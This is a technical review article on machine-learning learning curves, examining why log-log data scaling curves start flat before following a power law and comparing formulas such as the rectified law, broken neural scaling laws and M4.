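# Phase transitions in data scaling curves: the flat region before the power law

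## Learning curves and what a log-log plot shows

A learning curve shows how a machine-learning model's performance on new data changes with the number of training examples. Engineers use learning curves to estimate how much data a task needs, and researchers use them to study learning. In translation, speech recognition, image classification and language modelling, error tends to fall with the amount of data along a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Some curves stay almost flat while the training set is small, then bend down into the power law. Several papers call this bend a phase transition. It is less clear whether the flat stretch reflects how models learn or follows from drawing a curve with a finite starting value on logarithmic axes.

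### Loss, data and training time

Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, give a formal definition. Take a training set S_n of n examples drawn at random from some distribution, run a learning algorithm A on it, and measure the expected loss R of the resulting model on fresh examples from the same distribution. The learning curve is the average of that loss over all possible training sets of size n:

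R̄_n(A) = E[ R(A(S_n)) ].

Researchers can't compute this average exactly. In practice, they train a separate model on each of several subsets, often doubling the size from one to the next, and score every model on the same test set of examples that none of them saw in training. They need to retune settings such as the learning rate at each size, because the best values can depend strongly on the amount of data. Below, D is the number of training examples and L is the test loss.

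The usual loss for classifiers and language models is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, averaged over the test examples. For text, the average is over the tokens (word pieces) of the target. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a cross-entropy of ln 10, about 2.30, and one that assigns probability 1 to every correct answer has a cross-entropy of zero.

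A learning curve's starting point depends on the model's earlier training. A model trained from scratch has random weights at first, so it starts near chance level. Pre-training fits a model to a large general corpus, and fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset for one task. A fine-tuning curve therefore starts at the zero-shot loss, which is the pre-trained model's loss before it is trained on any task examples. In both cases the starting loss, L0, is finite.

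A learning curve plots error against dataset size, and each point is a finished training run on a dataset of a different size. Neural-network researchers also use "learning curve" for the plot of error against training steps, which follows one run on one fixed dataset. Viering and Loog call this second plot a "training curve". Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, also separates the two and warns that mixing them up often causes confusion.

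The distinction matters because plateaus are also common over training time. Novikov traces the idea of a plateau to 1899, when Bryan and Harter found that telegraphers learning their code went through stretches without visible progress while they moved from letters to words and from words to phrases. In grokking, the best-known modern case, accuracy on the training examples becomes high long before accuracy on held-out examples rises (*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, 2026). A grokking plateau differs from the flat region at the start of a curve over D because the model has all its data from the start and the delay is in optimization.

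The two can still be confused. Earlier experiments cited in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* found that larger datasets can shorten the delay. If every run stops after the same number of steps, a flat stretch over D may therefore appear only because the runs on small datasets had not finished, so a learning curve should compare fully trained models.

### Straight lines and local slopes

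A power law has the form L = a·D^(−β), with a and β positive. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log a − β·log D,

which is a straight line of slope −β in the variables log D and log L. Some made-up losses show what this looks like, and what two common departures from it look like.

| Training examples D | Power law | Same power law plus a floor of 1 | Flat start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
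| 1,000 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

In the power-law column, every tenfold increase in data halves the loss. The absolute gains shrink (2, then 1, then 0.5), but on a logarithmic axis each halving covers the same distance, so the points lie on a straight line. Its slope is log10(0.5), or about −0.30.

The local slope is this quantity at a single point of any curve, d log L / d log D. With measured data, it can be estimated from two neighbouring points by dividing the difference in log L by the difference in log D. For small changes, it gives the percentage change in loss for a one per cent change in data. In the flat-start column, the local slopes are −0.01, −0.18 and −0.30, so the curve gets steeper as data is added. In the column with a floor, a loss E that would remain even with unlimited data, they are −0.22, −0.18 and −0.12, so the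 curve gets shallower. A floor therefore bends the line in the opposite direction from a flat start.

Researchers often subtract the floor E from the loss L and study the excess loss, L − E. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, say the excess loss follows a power law where its logarithmic slope is constant at −β. Ten times the data then multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−β), and halving it takes 2^(1/β) times the data. In real applications, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) found exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, as reported in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. By this formula, halving the excess loss takes about seven times the data when the exponent is 0.35 and about 20,000 times when it is 0.07.

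A power law with a small exponent can look flat. With β = 0.07, doubling the data lowers the loss by less than five per cent. In a flat region before the power law, the local slope steepens as D increases, which a single measurement of a shallow slope cannot show.

A plot that looks straight is also weaker evidence of a power law than it seems. Viering and Loog point out that early deep-learning studies judged power laws by eye, without testing other formulas, and they consider the power law only a good candidate. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, add that scaling "laws" do not have the status of physical laws. The exponents can change with how the data is prepared, and even the functional form may be an artefact of overly constrained fits.

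### The three-region sketch

The flat start entered the deep-learning literature as part of a drawing. Hestness and colleagues, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, summed up their measurements in what they called a "cartoon sketch" of a learning curve on log-log axes, with three regions:

- In the small-data region the model has too few examples to do better than a best guess, such as always predicting the most likely answer.
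- In the power-law region each new example helps the model predict unseen ones, and the curve falls along a line whose steepness is the exponent.
- In the irreducible-error region the curve levels off at a floor, set by randomness in the data itself and by flaws such as mislabelled examples.

The sketch combines results from different experiments, and some parts have more evidence than others. Hestness and colleagues found a power-law region in every domain they tested. They reported the initial plateau for image classifiers trained on very small subsets of the data. They had reached the final plateau only in toy problems, not in any real application.

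Several later papers reused the sketch of a learning curve with three regions. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, reprinted it and placed most existing large-scale applications in the middle region. *Slice Tuner* (2020), a framework for deciding which data to acquire, adopted the three regions, as did *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (2020). *Strategies and impact of learning curve estimation for CNN-based image classification* (2023) used them to simulate a classifier that performs near chance up to a threshold number of examples and then follows a power law. Zhao and Ren redrew the sketch in their 2026 review and cautioned that a single exponent describes only the middle region.

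The simulation in the 2023 paper switches formulas at the threshold for modelling convenience, which produces a sharp corner. Real curves may or may not have a similar corner, and physics has a vocabulary for describing the difference.

### Crossover or phase transition

In physics, a phase transition is a change at which some property of a system stops varying smoothly with a control parameter such as temperature. Strictly speaking, this happens only in the limit of an infinitely large system, because the free energy has to become non-analytic (roughly, its value or one of its derivatives develops a jump or a kink). Phase transitions therefore "cannot take place in finite systems", as *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) puts it. Real systems only approximate this limit, although a pot of water with some 10^25 molecules does so very well.

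*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) applies these definitions to learning, with the amount of training data as the control parameter. It distinguishes a phase transition from a crossover, a "rapid but smooth" change in which nothing becomes singular, however large the system grows. Both appear in its analysis of a small attention network that learns to copy the previous token. In one version of the network, the theory predicts a discontinuous drop in loss at a particular dataset size. In a simplified version, the loss first falls through a continuous phase transition, and the copying pattern then emerges gradually through a crossover.

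A crossover and a true phase transition can look the same on a plot from a single experiment, because a crossover may be steep and a finite system rounds off a true transition. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* that a steep curve at one system size is therefore weak evidence of a true transition. For a better test, they trained small transformers on addition modulo a prime p, treating p as the system size and varying the fraction of all possible sums in the training set. They trained 50 networks for each combination of p and training fraction, and measured how strongly each network's internal representations concentrated in a few directions.

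As p grew, the change sharpened around a training fraction of roughly 0.4. The peak run-to-run fluctuations also kept growing with p, whereas they would level off in a smooth crossover. This is substantial evidence against one, though Bi and colleagues compared the growth with only one simple levelling-off formula. They could not determine whether the transition is continuous or discontinuous.

Much of the machine-learning literature uses "phase transition" more loosely. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) relays a caution from the physicist Yasaman Bahri and colleagues that in deep learning the term is a metaphor for a qualitative change of regime. The difference matters for extrapolation. A crossover does not happen at a single point, so any "transition size" read off the curve depends partly on convention, but the local slope changes gradually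 and can give warning. A discontinuous transition may come without warning. Lavie and colleagues note that the old solution can remain stable until the new one takes over, and in that case measurements from below the threshold give little information about what happens above it.

### A disputed discovery

The current interest in flat starts comes largely from Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*. They fine-tuned 30 language models on datasets of widely varying sizes and divided the resulting curves into a "pre-power phase", where the curve steepens as data is added, and a "power phase", where it is roughly straight. They call the change between the two a phase transition, though they model it as what a physicist would call a crossover, since the formula they fit is smooth at every positive D. *LENSLLM* (2025), a later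 work on choosing models for fine-tuning, adopted both the two phases and the name.

In the abstract of their 2024 paper, Lin and colleagues call the pre-power phase "previously unobserved". This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 sketch, which begins with a flat region, or with the papers that reused it. In the body of the paper, they write more cautiously that the phase has been "barely observed before" and attribute this to a focus on large datasets. Even the smallest training sets in the earlier scaling studies they have in mind held around 100,000 samples, enough for the models to be in the power phase already.

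The claim of novelty is easier to defend if it is limited to pre-trained models. The sketch describes models that begin by guessing, but a pre-trained model usually begins with some relevant knowledge, so a flat region at the start of its curve may not be the same phenomenon. The flat region also matters more in practice for pre-trained models, because fine-tuning datasets range from hundreds to millions of examples and can fall on either side of the bend.

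A flat start to the learning curve can mislead pilot studies. Because labelled data is expensive, teams often train on a small sample and extrapolate the learning curve to decide whether to collect more. Viering and Loog describe progressive sampling, a related method that enlarges the training set step by step and stops once the slope becomes too flat. In the flat-start column of the table above, this rule could stop at 1,000 examples, after a tenfold increase in data had lowered the loss only from 4.0 to 3.9, even though the loss falls to 1.3 at 100,000 examples. A team cannot tell from the pilot alone whether more data would not help or the sample is still too small. *Slice Tuner* acknowledges that its learning curves may be useless when all the pilot subsets lie in the small-data region. The model's training may also be at fault, since Hestness and colleagues saw badly tuned or badly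 initialized models stuck at best-guess accuracy on datasets large enough for the power law.

How to read a flat pilot curve therefore depends on whether flat starts are common in real tasks, whether a few noisy training runs can show that a curve has begun to steepen, and what causes the flatness. The cause matters most for deciding what to do next. If the flatness comes only from plotting a finite starting loss on a logarithmic axis, a plot of the improvement, L0 − L, should show progress from the first examples. If the task contains structure that no model can learn below some threshold of data, only a larger training set will help.

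## Why a curve with a finite starting loss must begin flat

Any continuous learning curve with a finite starting loss must flatten out at the far left of a log-log plot. The standard formula for learning curves cannot produce this flat start, because its loss becomes infinite as the training set shrinks to zero. Only experiments can show where the flat part ends and how sharply the curve bends there.

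### The standard law bends the wrong way

Researchers who fit learning curves usually begin with a power law plus a floor. Lin and colleagues write down a slightly more general version, which covers several published laws, and call it the vanilla law:

L(D) = (B/D^β + E)^α.

All four constants are positive. With α = 1, this is the ordinary power law plus a floor of E. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to log D gives the local slope:

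d log L / d log D = −αβB / (B + E·D^β).

Only D^β on the right changes with the amount of data. As it grows, the denominator grows and the slope shrinks towards zero. The curve is therefore steepest at the far left, where its slope is close to −αβ, and it flattens from there. Lin and colleagues likewise state in their Theorem 3.1 that, on log-log axes, the derivative of the vanilla law is negative and never decreases.

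A flat start needs the opposite, which no choice of the four constants can produce. The formula also fails at the starting point, because B/D^β grows without limit as D approaches zero. The law therefore predicts an infinite loss for a model with no task data.

The vanilla law can still fit large datasets very well. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained neural machine translation models on 500,000 to 512 million sentence pairs and fitted

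L(D) = α(1/D + C)^p,

which is the vanilla law with β = 1. They chose it to meet three conditions: the loss should fall with more data, it should approach a finite constant, and it should approach that constant in proportion to 1/D. None of these conditions concerns small datasets.

The local slope of this formula is −p/(1 + CD). With the exponents Bansal and colleagues fitted, the slope starts near −1/4 and shrinks to half that size where CD = 1. They call the change around this point a "smooth phase transition" from a regime limited by data to one limited by the model's capacity. This bend is at the opposite end of the curve from the flat start and makes the curve shallower instead of steeper. The good fit is not evidence against an earlier flat region, because their smallest training set already held half a million sentence pairs.

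### A finite start gives a horizontal line

Suppose instead that the loss has a finite, positive value L0 at D = 0 and changes continuously from there. On a logarithmic axis, each equal step to the left divides D by the same factor, so the axis runs through 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and so on without reaching zero. As D shrinks, log L approaches log L0, so the curve approaches a horizontal line at the starting loss.

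The local slope approaches zero for the same reason. When D is small enough, log L is close to log L0 at both D and 10D, so it barely changes over a tenfold increase in data. This argument doesn't depend on how the model learns, so it applies to a lookup table as much as to a language model. The flat start reflects the logarithmic axis, on which going from 1 example to 10 takes up the same width as going from 100,000 to a million, although the first step adds nine examples and the second adds 900,000.

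Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues gave essentially this explanation for image classifiers in *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), although they plotted error against training compute instead of dataset size. The smallest models, at the low-compute end of the plot, did better than a power law would predict. The error predicted by a power law rises without limit as compute shrinks, but even a trivial rule, such as always naming the most common class, gets some images right. Zhai and colleagues expected cross-entropy to level off eventually too, though perhaps at a worse level of performance than accuracy does.

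The flat part may be impossible to measure, because a real dataset has at least one example and the curve may be flat only below that size. The argument also applies only to a flat part at L0, so a shallow stretch at a much lower loss is a different feature.

Both limits matter for the data of Lin and colleagues. When they fine-tuned LaMini-GPT-1.5B, a small instruction-following model, on English–Chinese translation, its loss fell from 2.742 with no task data to 2.710 with 200 examples and 2.660 with 400. This curve starts near a horizontal line at L0. When they fine-tuned the multilingual model mT5-large on FLAN, a collection of instruction-following tasks, its loss fell from 20.843 with no task data to 2.596 with 200 examples. Any flat start near 20.8 had ended before the first measurement after fine-tuning.

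Yet the mT5-large curve is shallow after that drop, with a local slope of about −0.04 between 200 and 400 examples. A finite starting loss does not explain this shallow stretch, because most of the initial loss is already gone by then. On a plot that omits the zero-shot loss, the stretch can look like the flat start that a finite starting loss produces.

### The steepest point of the rectified law

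The rectified law of Lin and colleagues adds a constant to the denominator:

L(D) = B/(D_l + D^β) + E.

The starting loss is now finite, at L0 = B/D_l + E. Lin and colleagues interpret D_l as a measure of task data learned in pre-training, but the algebra doesn't depend on that interpretation.

To find the local slope, write u for D^β. A small change in log D changes u by βu times as much, which gives

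d log L / d log D = −βBu / [(D_l + u)(B + E·D_l + E·u)].

When u is small, the numerator is small and the curve is flat. When u is large, the denominator grows like u² and the curve is flat again, this time because the loss is close to its floor. The slope must be steepest somewhere in between. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by u leaves −βB on top and

D_l(B + E·D_l)/u + (B + 2E·D_l) + E·u

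below. This sum is smallest when its first and last terms are equal, so the steepest point is at

D^β = √(D_l² + B·D_l/E).

This is an inflection point, where the curve starts bending the other way. In Theorem 3.3, Lin and colleagues give the same location and show that the log-log curve steepens everywhere to its left and becomes shallower everywhere to its right. They identify the left side with the pre-power phase and the right side with the power phase.

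The result becomes simpler when it uses the starting loss and the floor. At the inflection, the loss equals √(L0·E), which on a logarithmic axis is exactly halfway between the starting loss and the floor. The slope there is

−β · (√L0 − √E)/(√L0 + √E).

The steepest slope on the plot is therefore always shallower than −β, and the shortfall depends only on the ratio of the starting loss to the floor. The starting loss would have to be 361 times the floor for the slope to reach 90 per cent of −β. If the floor were zero, the curve would have no inflection and would keep steepening towards −β.

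Theorems 3.1 and 3.3 are about formulas, so only experiments can show whether real models follow the rectified law. The rectified law fitted the fine-tuning measurements of Lin and colleagues much more closely than the vanilla law did.

### A straight stretch with the wrong exponent

The plot can be misleading, as a simple example shows. If β = 0.5, D_l = 40, B = 80 and E = 1, the starting loss is 80/40 + 1 = 3. At the inflection, D^β is √(1,600 + 3,200) = √4,800, so D is 4,800.

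| Training examples D | Test loss | Local slope of the loss | Local slope of the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.95 | −0.008 | −0.012 |
| 100 | 2.60 | −0.062 | −0.100 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | −0.116 | −0.221 |
| 4,800 | 1.73 | −0.134 | −0.317 |
| 25,000 | 1.40 | −0.115 | −0.399 |
| 100,000 | 1.22 | −0.081 | −0.444 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.08 | −0.034 | −0.481 |

Between 1,000 and 25,000 examples, the local slope of the loss stays between −0.115 and −0.134. A straight line through the endpoints of this range has a slope of −0.128 and stays within half a per cent of the true curve. An experimenter with data from this range could reasonably report a power law with an exponent of about 0.13, although the true exponent is 0.5.

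Extending the line increases the error. At one million examples, the straight line predicts a loss of 0.88, while the true loss is 1.08. The prediction is below the floor of 1, the lowest loss possible with any amount of data.

Any smooth curve with an inflection has a stretch that looks straight, because the curvature is zero at the inflection and the gap between the curve and its tangent there grows only with the cube of the distance along the logarithmic axis. When a curve with a floor starts flat, steepens and then runs straight for a factor of 25 in data, a good linear fit to the straight part does not show whether it is a power law or just the region around the inflection, since either may fit well.

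### How wide the crossover is

Subtracting the floor removes the second bend and leaves only the one at the start. The excess loss under the rectified law is B/(D_l + D^β), and its local slope on log-log axes is

−β · D^β/(D_l + D^β).

This slope falls monotonically from zero to −β, as the last column of the table shows. It reaches 10 per cent of −β when D^β = D_l/9 and 90 per cent when D^β = 9·D_l. Between these two points D^β grows 81-fold, so D grows by a factor of 81^(1/β).

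With β = 0.5, that factor is 81², or about 6,600, so the crossover is very broad. In the example, the change starts at about 20 examples and is 90 per cent complete only at about 130,000. At the inflection, where the total loss looks most like a power law, the slope of the excess loss is only 63 per cent of its final value.

Smaller exponents make the bend broader still. Hestness and colleagues found values of β from 0.07 to 0.35 in real applications. The same change would need 280,000 times as much data at β = 0.35 and roughly 10^27 times as much at β = 0.07. No dataset could span the second increase, so an experiment would cover only part of the bend.

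Under the rectified law, another choice of axes removes the bend altogether. The improvement since the start is

L0 − L = (B/D_l) · D^β/(D_l + D^β).

Dividing the excess loss by this improvement gives

(L − E)/(L0 − L) = D_l · D^(−β).

The left side is the ratio of the remaining reducible loss to the loss that training has already removed. This ratio follows an exact power law at every dataset size. In the example, it is 4 at 100 examples, 1 at 1,600, 0.4 at 10,000 and 0.04 at one million. On log-log axes, these values lie on a straight line of slope −0.5, with no flat start and no floor.

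Lin and colleagues introduced the rectified law to capture a phase transition, but by this measure the law describes steady progress from the first example on. If the law is correct, the division into a pre-power phase and a power phase comes from plotting the total loss. Applying this test to measured data requires accurate values for both L0 and E, since a small error in either distorts one end of the line.

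### Older formulas for the same shape

Several earlier formulas also have a finite starting loss. They agree on the flat start and differ mainly in how sharply the curve bends away from it. The most flexible is the broken neural scaling law, or BNSL, which Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, built by joining several power laws smoothly. With a single join, or "break", and a flat first segment, it reads

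L(D) = a + b·(1 + (D/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Here a is the floor, a + b is the starting loss, d is the location of the break and c₁ is the final exponent. Smaller values of f make the bend more abrupt. The slope of the excess loss goes from 10 to 90 per cent of its final value while D grows by a factor of 81^f.

The rectified law is a special case. Taking D_l out of its denominator gives

L(D) = E + (B/D_l)·(1 + D^β/D_l)^(−1),

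which is the one-break BNSL with a = E, b = B/D_l, d = D_l^(1/β), c₁ = β and f = 1/β. In the worked example, the break is at 1,600 examples and f is 2. The BNSL has separate constants for the final exponent and the sharpness, whereas the rectified law uses β for both. This saves a parameter, but it means that any curve with a small exponent must also have a wide bend.

The general BNSL has one more constant, c₀, for the slope of the first segment. Caballero and colleagues set c₀ to zero when a curve begins with a flat region of random guessing, and they remark that many curves have no such region. This does not contradict the argument from a finite start, because with c₀ above zero the formula gives an infinite loss at D = 0, as the vanilla law does, so it can only describe data sizes beyond the flat part. Caballero and colleagues also define "phase transition", as other papers use it, to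 mean any scaling behaviour with at least one break. By that definition, every flat start followed by a power law contains a phase transition, however gradual the bend.

An earlier formula comes from Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, who modelled the effects of dataset size and model size together. They required the error to equal the random-guess level when either size goes to zero. This requirement was an addition to the regularities they drew from their measurements, which concerned power laws, saturation and smoothness. For a model of fixed size, their formula simplifies to

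L(D) = L0 · g/√(g² + η²), with g = D^(−β) + c.

The constant η sets where the bend occurs. If c is zero, the formula is a one-break BNSL with f = 1/(2β), so its bend is half as wide on a logarithmic axis as the rectified law's. Rosenfeld and colleagues say they chose this form of the transition purely for convenience and left its true nature to future work. The sharpness of the bend is therefore an assumption, although the formula as a whole fitted their data well.

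The formula of Zhai and colleagues is a shifted power law. With D in place of their compute variable, it is

L(D) = a(D + d)^(−b) + c.

The shifted law is a one-break BNSL with f = 1, so the change from 10 to 90 per cent takes an 81-fold increase in data whatever the exponent. It adds its constant to D before taking the power, whereas the rectified law adds its constant afterwards. Over the first few examples, the improvement L0 − L under the shifted law is proportional to D, so four times the data brings four times the improvement. Under the rectified law it is proportional to D^β, so with β = 0.5 four times the data only doubles it.

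The next table compares the widths for two final exponents. One of them, 0.25, is close to the slope Bansal and colleagues found in translation.

| Formula | Sharpness f | Growth in D from 10% to 90% of the final slope, exponent 0.5 | Same, exponent 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted power law | 1 | 81-fold | 81-fold |
| Random-guess formula with c = 0 | 1/(2β) | 81-fold | 6,561-fold |
| Rectified law | 1/β | 6,561-fold | about 43 million-fold |
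| One-break BNSL | free | 81^f | 81^f |

All of these curves are smooth and start flat, and they can share the same starting loss and final exponent. A finite starting loss therefore does not determine the width of the bend. Measuring the width could rule out some of these formulas, but the measurements would have to cover enough of the curve on both sides of the bend.

### Two functions called M3

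Comparisons between these formulas are harder to read because the label M3 is used for two different functions. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) numbers the formulas it compares from M1 to M4. M1 is a plain power law, M2 adds a floor, and M3 is the translation formula of Bansal and colleagues, α(1/D + C)^p, which has an infinite starting loss and cannot begin flat. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses M3 for the same formula.

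In their text, Caballero and colleagues give M3 as the shifted power law, a(x + d)^b + c, and credit it to both Zhai and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues. Their table of formulas instead gives a(x^(−1) + d)^(−b) + c, which is the translation formula with an extra constant. The original papers show that these are different laws. In the shifted law, d makes the curve level off at small x, whereas the corresponding constant in the translation formula makes it level off at large x.

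The mix-up affects Caballero and colleagues' claim that M3 can have an inflection on log-log axes. The claim is true of the shifted power law, but the formula in their table only gets shallower, with or without the added constant. The mix-up also affects how to read their main benchmark results. They obtained the scores for M1 to M4 from the researchers who had defined M3 as the translation formula, so the M3 scores are not a test of the shifted power law.

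### M4 and the test of its exponent

M4 is the closest relative of the rectified law. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues began with a weighted average of the starting loss and the floor, in which the ratio of the two weights falls as a power of D. They then added an exponent α so that the formula would also include the ordinary power law with a floor. In the notation used here, the result is

(L − E)/(L0 − L)^α = κ·D^(−β).

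This α is unrelated to the outer exponent of the vanilla law. When α = 1, the equation is the same as the ratio derived above for the rectified law, with κ = D_l. The rectified law is therefore M4 as it stood before Alabdulmohsin and colleagues added their exponent. They fixed the starting loss L0 at chance level in their main tests, though they saw similar results when they fitted it, while Lin and colleagues let the fitted constants determine it.

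Lin and colleagues discuss M4, along with the BNSL and the formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues, as earlier attempts to connect random guessing with the power-law region. They say these use extra parameters to join separately modelled phases, and present their own rectified law as a simpler alternative with a single new term. M4 and the rectified law are algebraically close, and with L0 fixed, both have four constants to fit.

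The exponent α controls how the curve leaves its starting value. Lee and colleagues describe it as the degree to which the curve initially stays near the start. The early improvement L0 − L grows in proportion to D^(β/α). With β = 0.5 and α = 0.1 it grows as D^5, so the loss barely changes over the first examples and then drops suddenly. As α falls towards zero, the curve approaches a sharp corner, flat at L0 until it meets the power law. At α = 0.5, D^β must grow 21-fold for the slope of the excess loss to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final value, compared with 81-fold at α = 1. When α is exactly zero, the finite starting loss disappears and only the ordinary power law with a floor remains.

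Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested whether they needed the exponent α. They pre-trained six image-classification networks on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million images. They then measured each network's error rate on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, when a classifier had only ten labelled images per class to learn from. They fitted the formula with and without α to the first half of the range of pre-training examples and used each fit to predict the second half.

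The version without α, which is mathematically the rectified law, did worse for all six networks. Its root-mean-square error in the logarithm of the error rate was 0.031 to 0.051, compared with 0.009 to 0.031 for the full M4. On each network, its error was 1.6 to 4.4 times as large. The test scored predictions outside the fitted range, so the full formula extrapolated better and did not just fit the original points more closely.

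This counts against α = 1 as a general rule, but it is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning. The networks' scores were error rates, not cross-entropy. The horizontal axis was the number of examples seen during pre-training, including repeats, so the points were not separate, fully trained models as they are on a learning curve over D. The ablation table lists prediction errors but not the fitted values of α, so it does not show whether the real bends were sharper or broader than the rectified law's.

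Lin and colleagues compared their law only with the vanilla law, which cannot start flat. Their result therefore favours a formula with a finite starting loss, but it does not test whether α = 1 gives the right sharpness. Fitting M4 to the same fine-tuning curves with α free would test this. Values of α well below 1 would suggest a sharper bend than the rectified law can produce.

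## Flat starts at chance level when models are trained from scratch

A classifier with no useful knowledge can only guess, so with K equally common classes, its cross-entropy starts at ln K and its error rate at 1 − 1/K. For a model trained from scratch, researchers can compare the low-data end of the learning curve with these values to check whether it lies at chance level.

### A linear classifier in 100 dimensions

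The simplest example comes from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, who used an artificial task where the lowest achievable error is known. They drew points at random from the surface of a sphere in 100 dimensions, labelled each point positive or negative according to its side of a fixed plane through the centre, and flipped each label with probability 0.2. A perfect classifier therefore gets 20 per cent of the noisy labels wrong, and guessing gets 50 per cent wrong. The researchers trained logistic regression, a standard method for finding a dividing plane from labelled examples.

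The error goes through three stages as the training set grows. At first, the classifier does little better than guessing. It then improves quickly, but the excess error follows a power law only in the third stage.

The geometry of the task explains the slow start. The error depends only on the angle θ between the learned direction (perpendicular to the learned plane) and the true one. The two planes disagree on a fraction θ/π of the sphere, and on those points the error is 0.8 instead of 0.2, so

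error = 0.2 + 0.6·θ/π.

In 100 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. A classifier trained on a few examples is therefore at an angle near 90 degrees to the correct direction, and its error is near 0.5.

A cruder learning rule than logistic regression makes the whole curve easy to estimate. The rule multiplies each training point by its label, adds up the results and uses the sum as the learned direction. The sum's component in the true direction grows in proportion to the number of examples D. Contributions in the other 99 directions mostly cancel, so their combined length grows only as √D. This gives tan θ ≈ 21/√D and the following errors.

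| Training examples D | Test error | Local slope of the excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.1% | −0.02 |
| 10 | 47.1% | −0.05 |
| 100 | 41.5% | −0.17 |
| 1,000 | 31.1% | −0.39 |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | −0.49 |
| 100,000 | 21.3% | −0.50 |

The slope goes from 10 to 90 per cent of its final value between about 9 and 2,500 examples, a 270-fold increase in data. With the same final exponent of 0.5, the rectified law would need a 6,561-fold increase. Even this very simple learner's curve therefore bends more sharply than the rectified law allows, though the bend is still a smooth crossover.

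Under this rule, the slope never exceeds its final value. The fast middle stage of logistic regression could be this kind of gradual steepening, or the curve could briefly become steeper than the final power law. M4 cannot reproduce such an overshoot, yet it extrapolated well even when Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted it to data from the early stages, so any overshoot was probably small. The ordinary power law with a floor was accurate only when they fitted it to the last stage alone, so anyone who uses it has to discard both the flat stage and the fast middle one.

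### ImageNet below 25 images per class

The best-known plateau in a real task comes from 2017 experiments by Hestness and colleagues on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They trained ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks, on subsets with 1 to 800 images per class. For each subset, they searched for the best model size between 89,000 and 121 million parameters.

Below roughly 25 images per class, the models performed about as well as random guessing. Their cross-entropy was above ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and their error rates were near 99.9 per cent. With more data, the curves followed power laws with a different exponent for each measure:

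- −0.309 for top-1 error, which counts only the model's first guess.
- −0.488 for top-5 error, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses.
- −0.35 for cross-entropy.

Plotting error rates on a logarithmic axis can hide early learning. A model with 5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet is right 50 times as often as chance, but its error has fallen only from 99.9 to 95 per cent. On a plot that also shows the later power law, this model would look close to the plateau.

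Cross-entropy can hide early learning for a different reason. A model with a cross-entropy above 6.9 does worse than one that gives every class equal probability, because it is confidently wrong on many test images. Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, examined this overconfidence in networks trained on subsets of ImageNet and other datasets, with as few as 2.3 ImageNet images per class. As training continued on small subsets, the error rate on new images stayed roughly level, but the cross-entropy got much worse because the networks were too confident.

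Bornschein and colleagues corrected this by calibrating each network, dividing its output scores by a single number chosen on held-out examples. A large divisor pushes the probabilities towards equality, so a calibrated network is unlikely to score worse than chance. After calibration, the cross-entropy closely tracked the error rate. For very small datasets, the cross-entropy of all their models started near ln K on average, as expected from the argument that the starting loss is finite.

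The ImageNet bend also looks sharp. If the curve is flat up to 25 images per class and straight from there to 800, the power-law region covers only a 32-fold increase in data. Under the rectified law with an exponent of 0.35, the bend alone would span a 280,000-fold increase. Either the real bend is much sharper than that law allows, or the straight stretch is part of a wider bend and its slope is not the final exponent. The ImageNet subsets span only an 800-fold range, which is too narrow to tell which is true by eye.

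### Why language models show no plateau

Hestness and colleagues found no such plateau in language modelling. They trained models to predict the next word on 0.1 to 40 per cent of the Billion Word Dataset, a large collection of English text. The loss followed a power law from the smallest sample upwards, with an exponent of about −0.066. The exponent was almost the same for two quite different network designs. For models that predicted the next character, the loss followed a power law from 0.01 per cent of the dataset, with an exponent of about −0.09.

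The smallest language-model training samples were probably already too large to show a plateau. Every word in a text is a training example for a next-word model, so 0.1 per cent of the corpus supplied about a million examples. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that is an average of about 100 examples per word. On ImageNet, the plateau had ended by about 25 examples per class. Word frequencies are also very uneven, so a language model can beat uniform guessing just by learning which words are common.

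A small exponent also means that any plateau below the measured range may cover only very small datasets. At an exponent of 0.066, the loss doubles only when the data shrinks by a factor of nearly 40,000. If the loss on the million-word sample was half the chance level, the power law would reach chance at about 26 words. The power law would surely break down long before then, but the flat start might still be visible only in very small samples.

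In *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation*, Amram, Faroughy and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model-style network on jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. They converted each particle into one of 32,768 tokens and trained the network to predict the next one. Uniform guessing gives a loss of 10.40, and they estimated the loss floor at 7.19. With the smallest dataset, of 6.4 million tokens, the network's loss had already fallen 88 per cent of the way from chance level to the floor.

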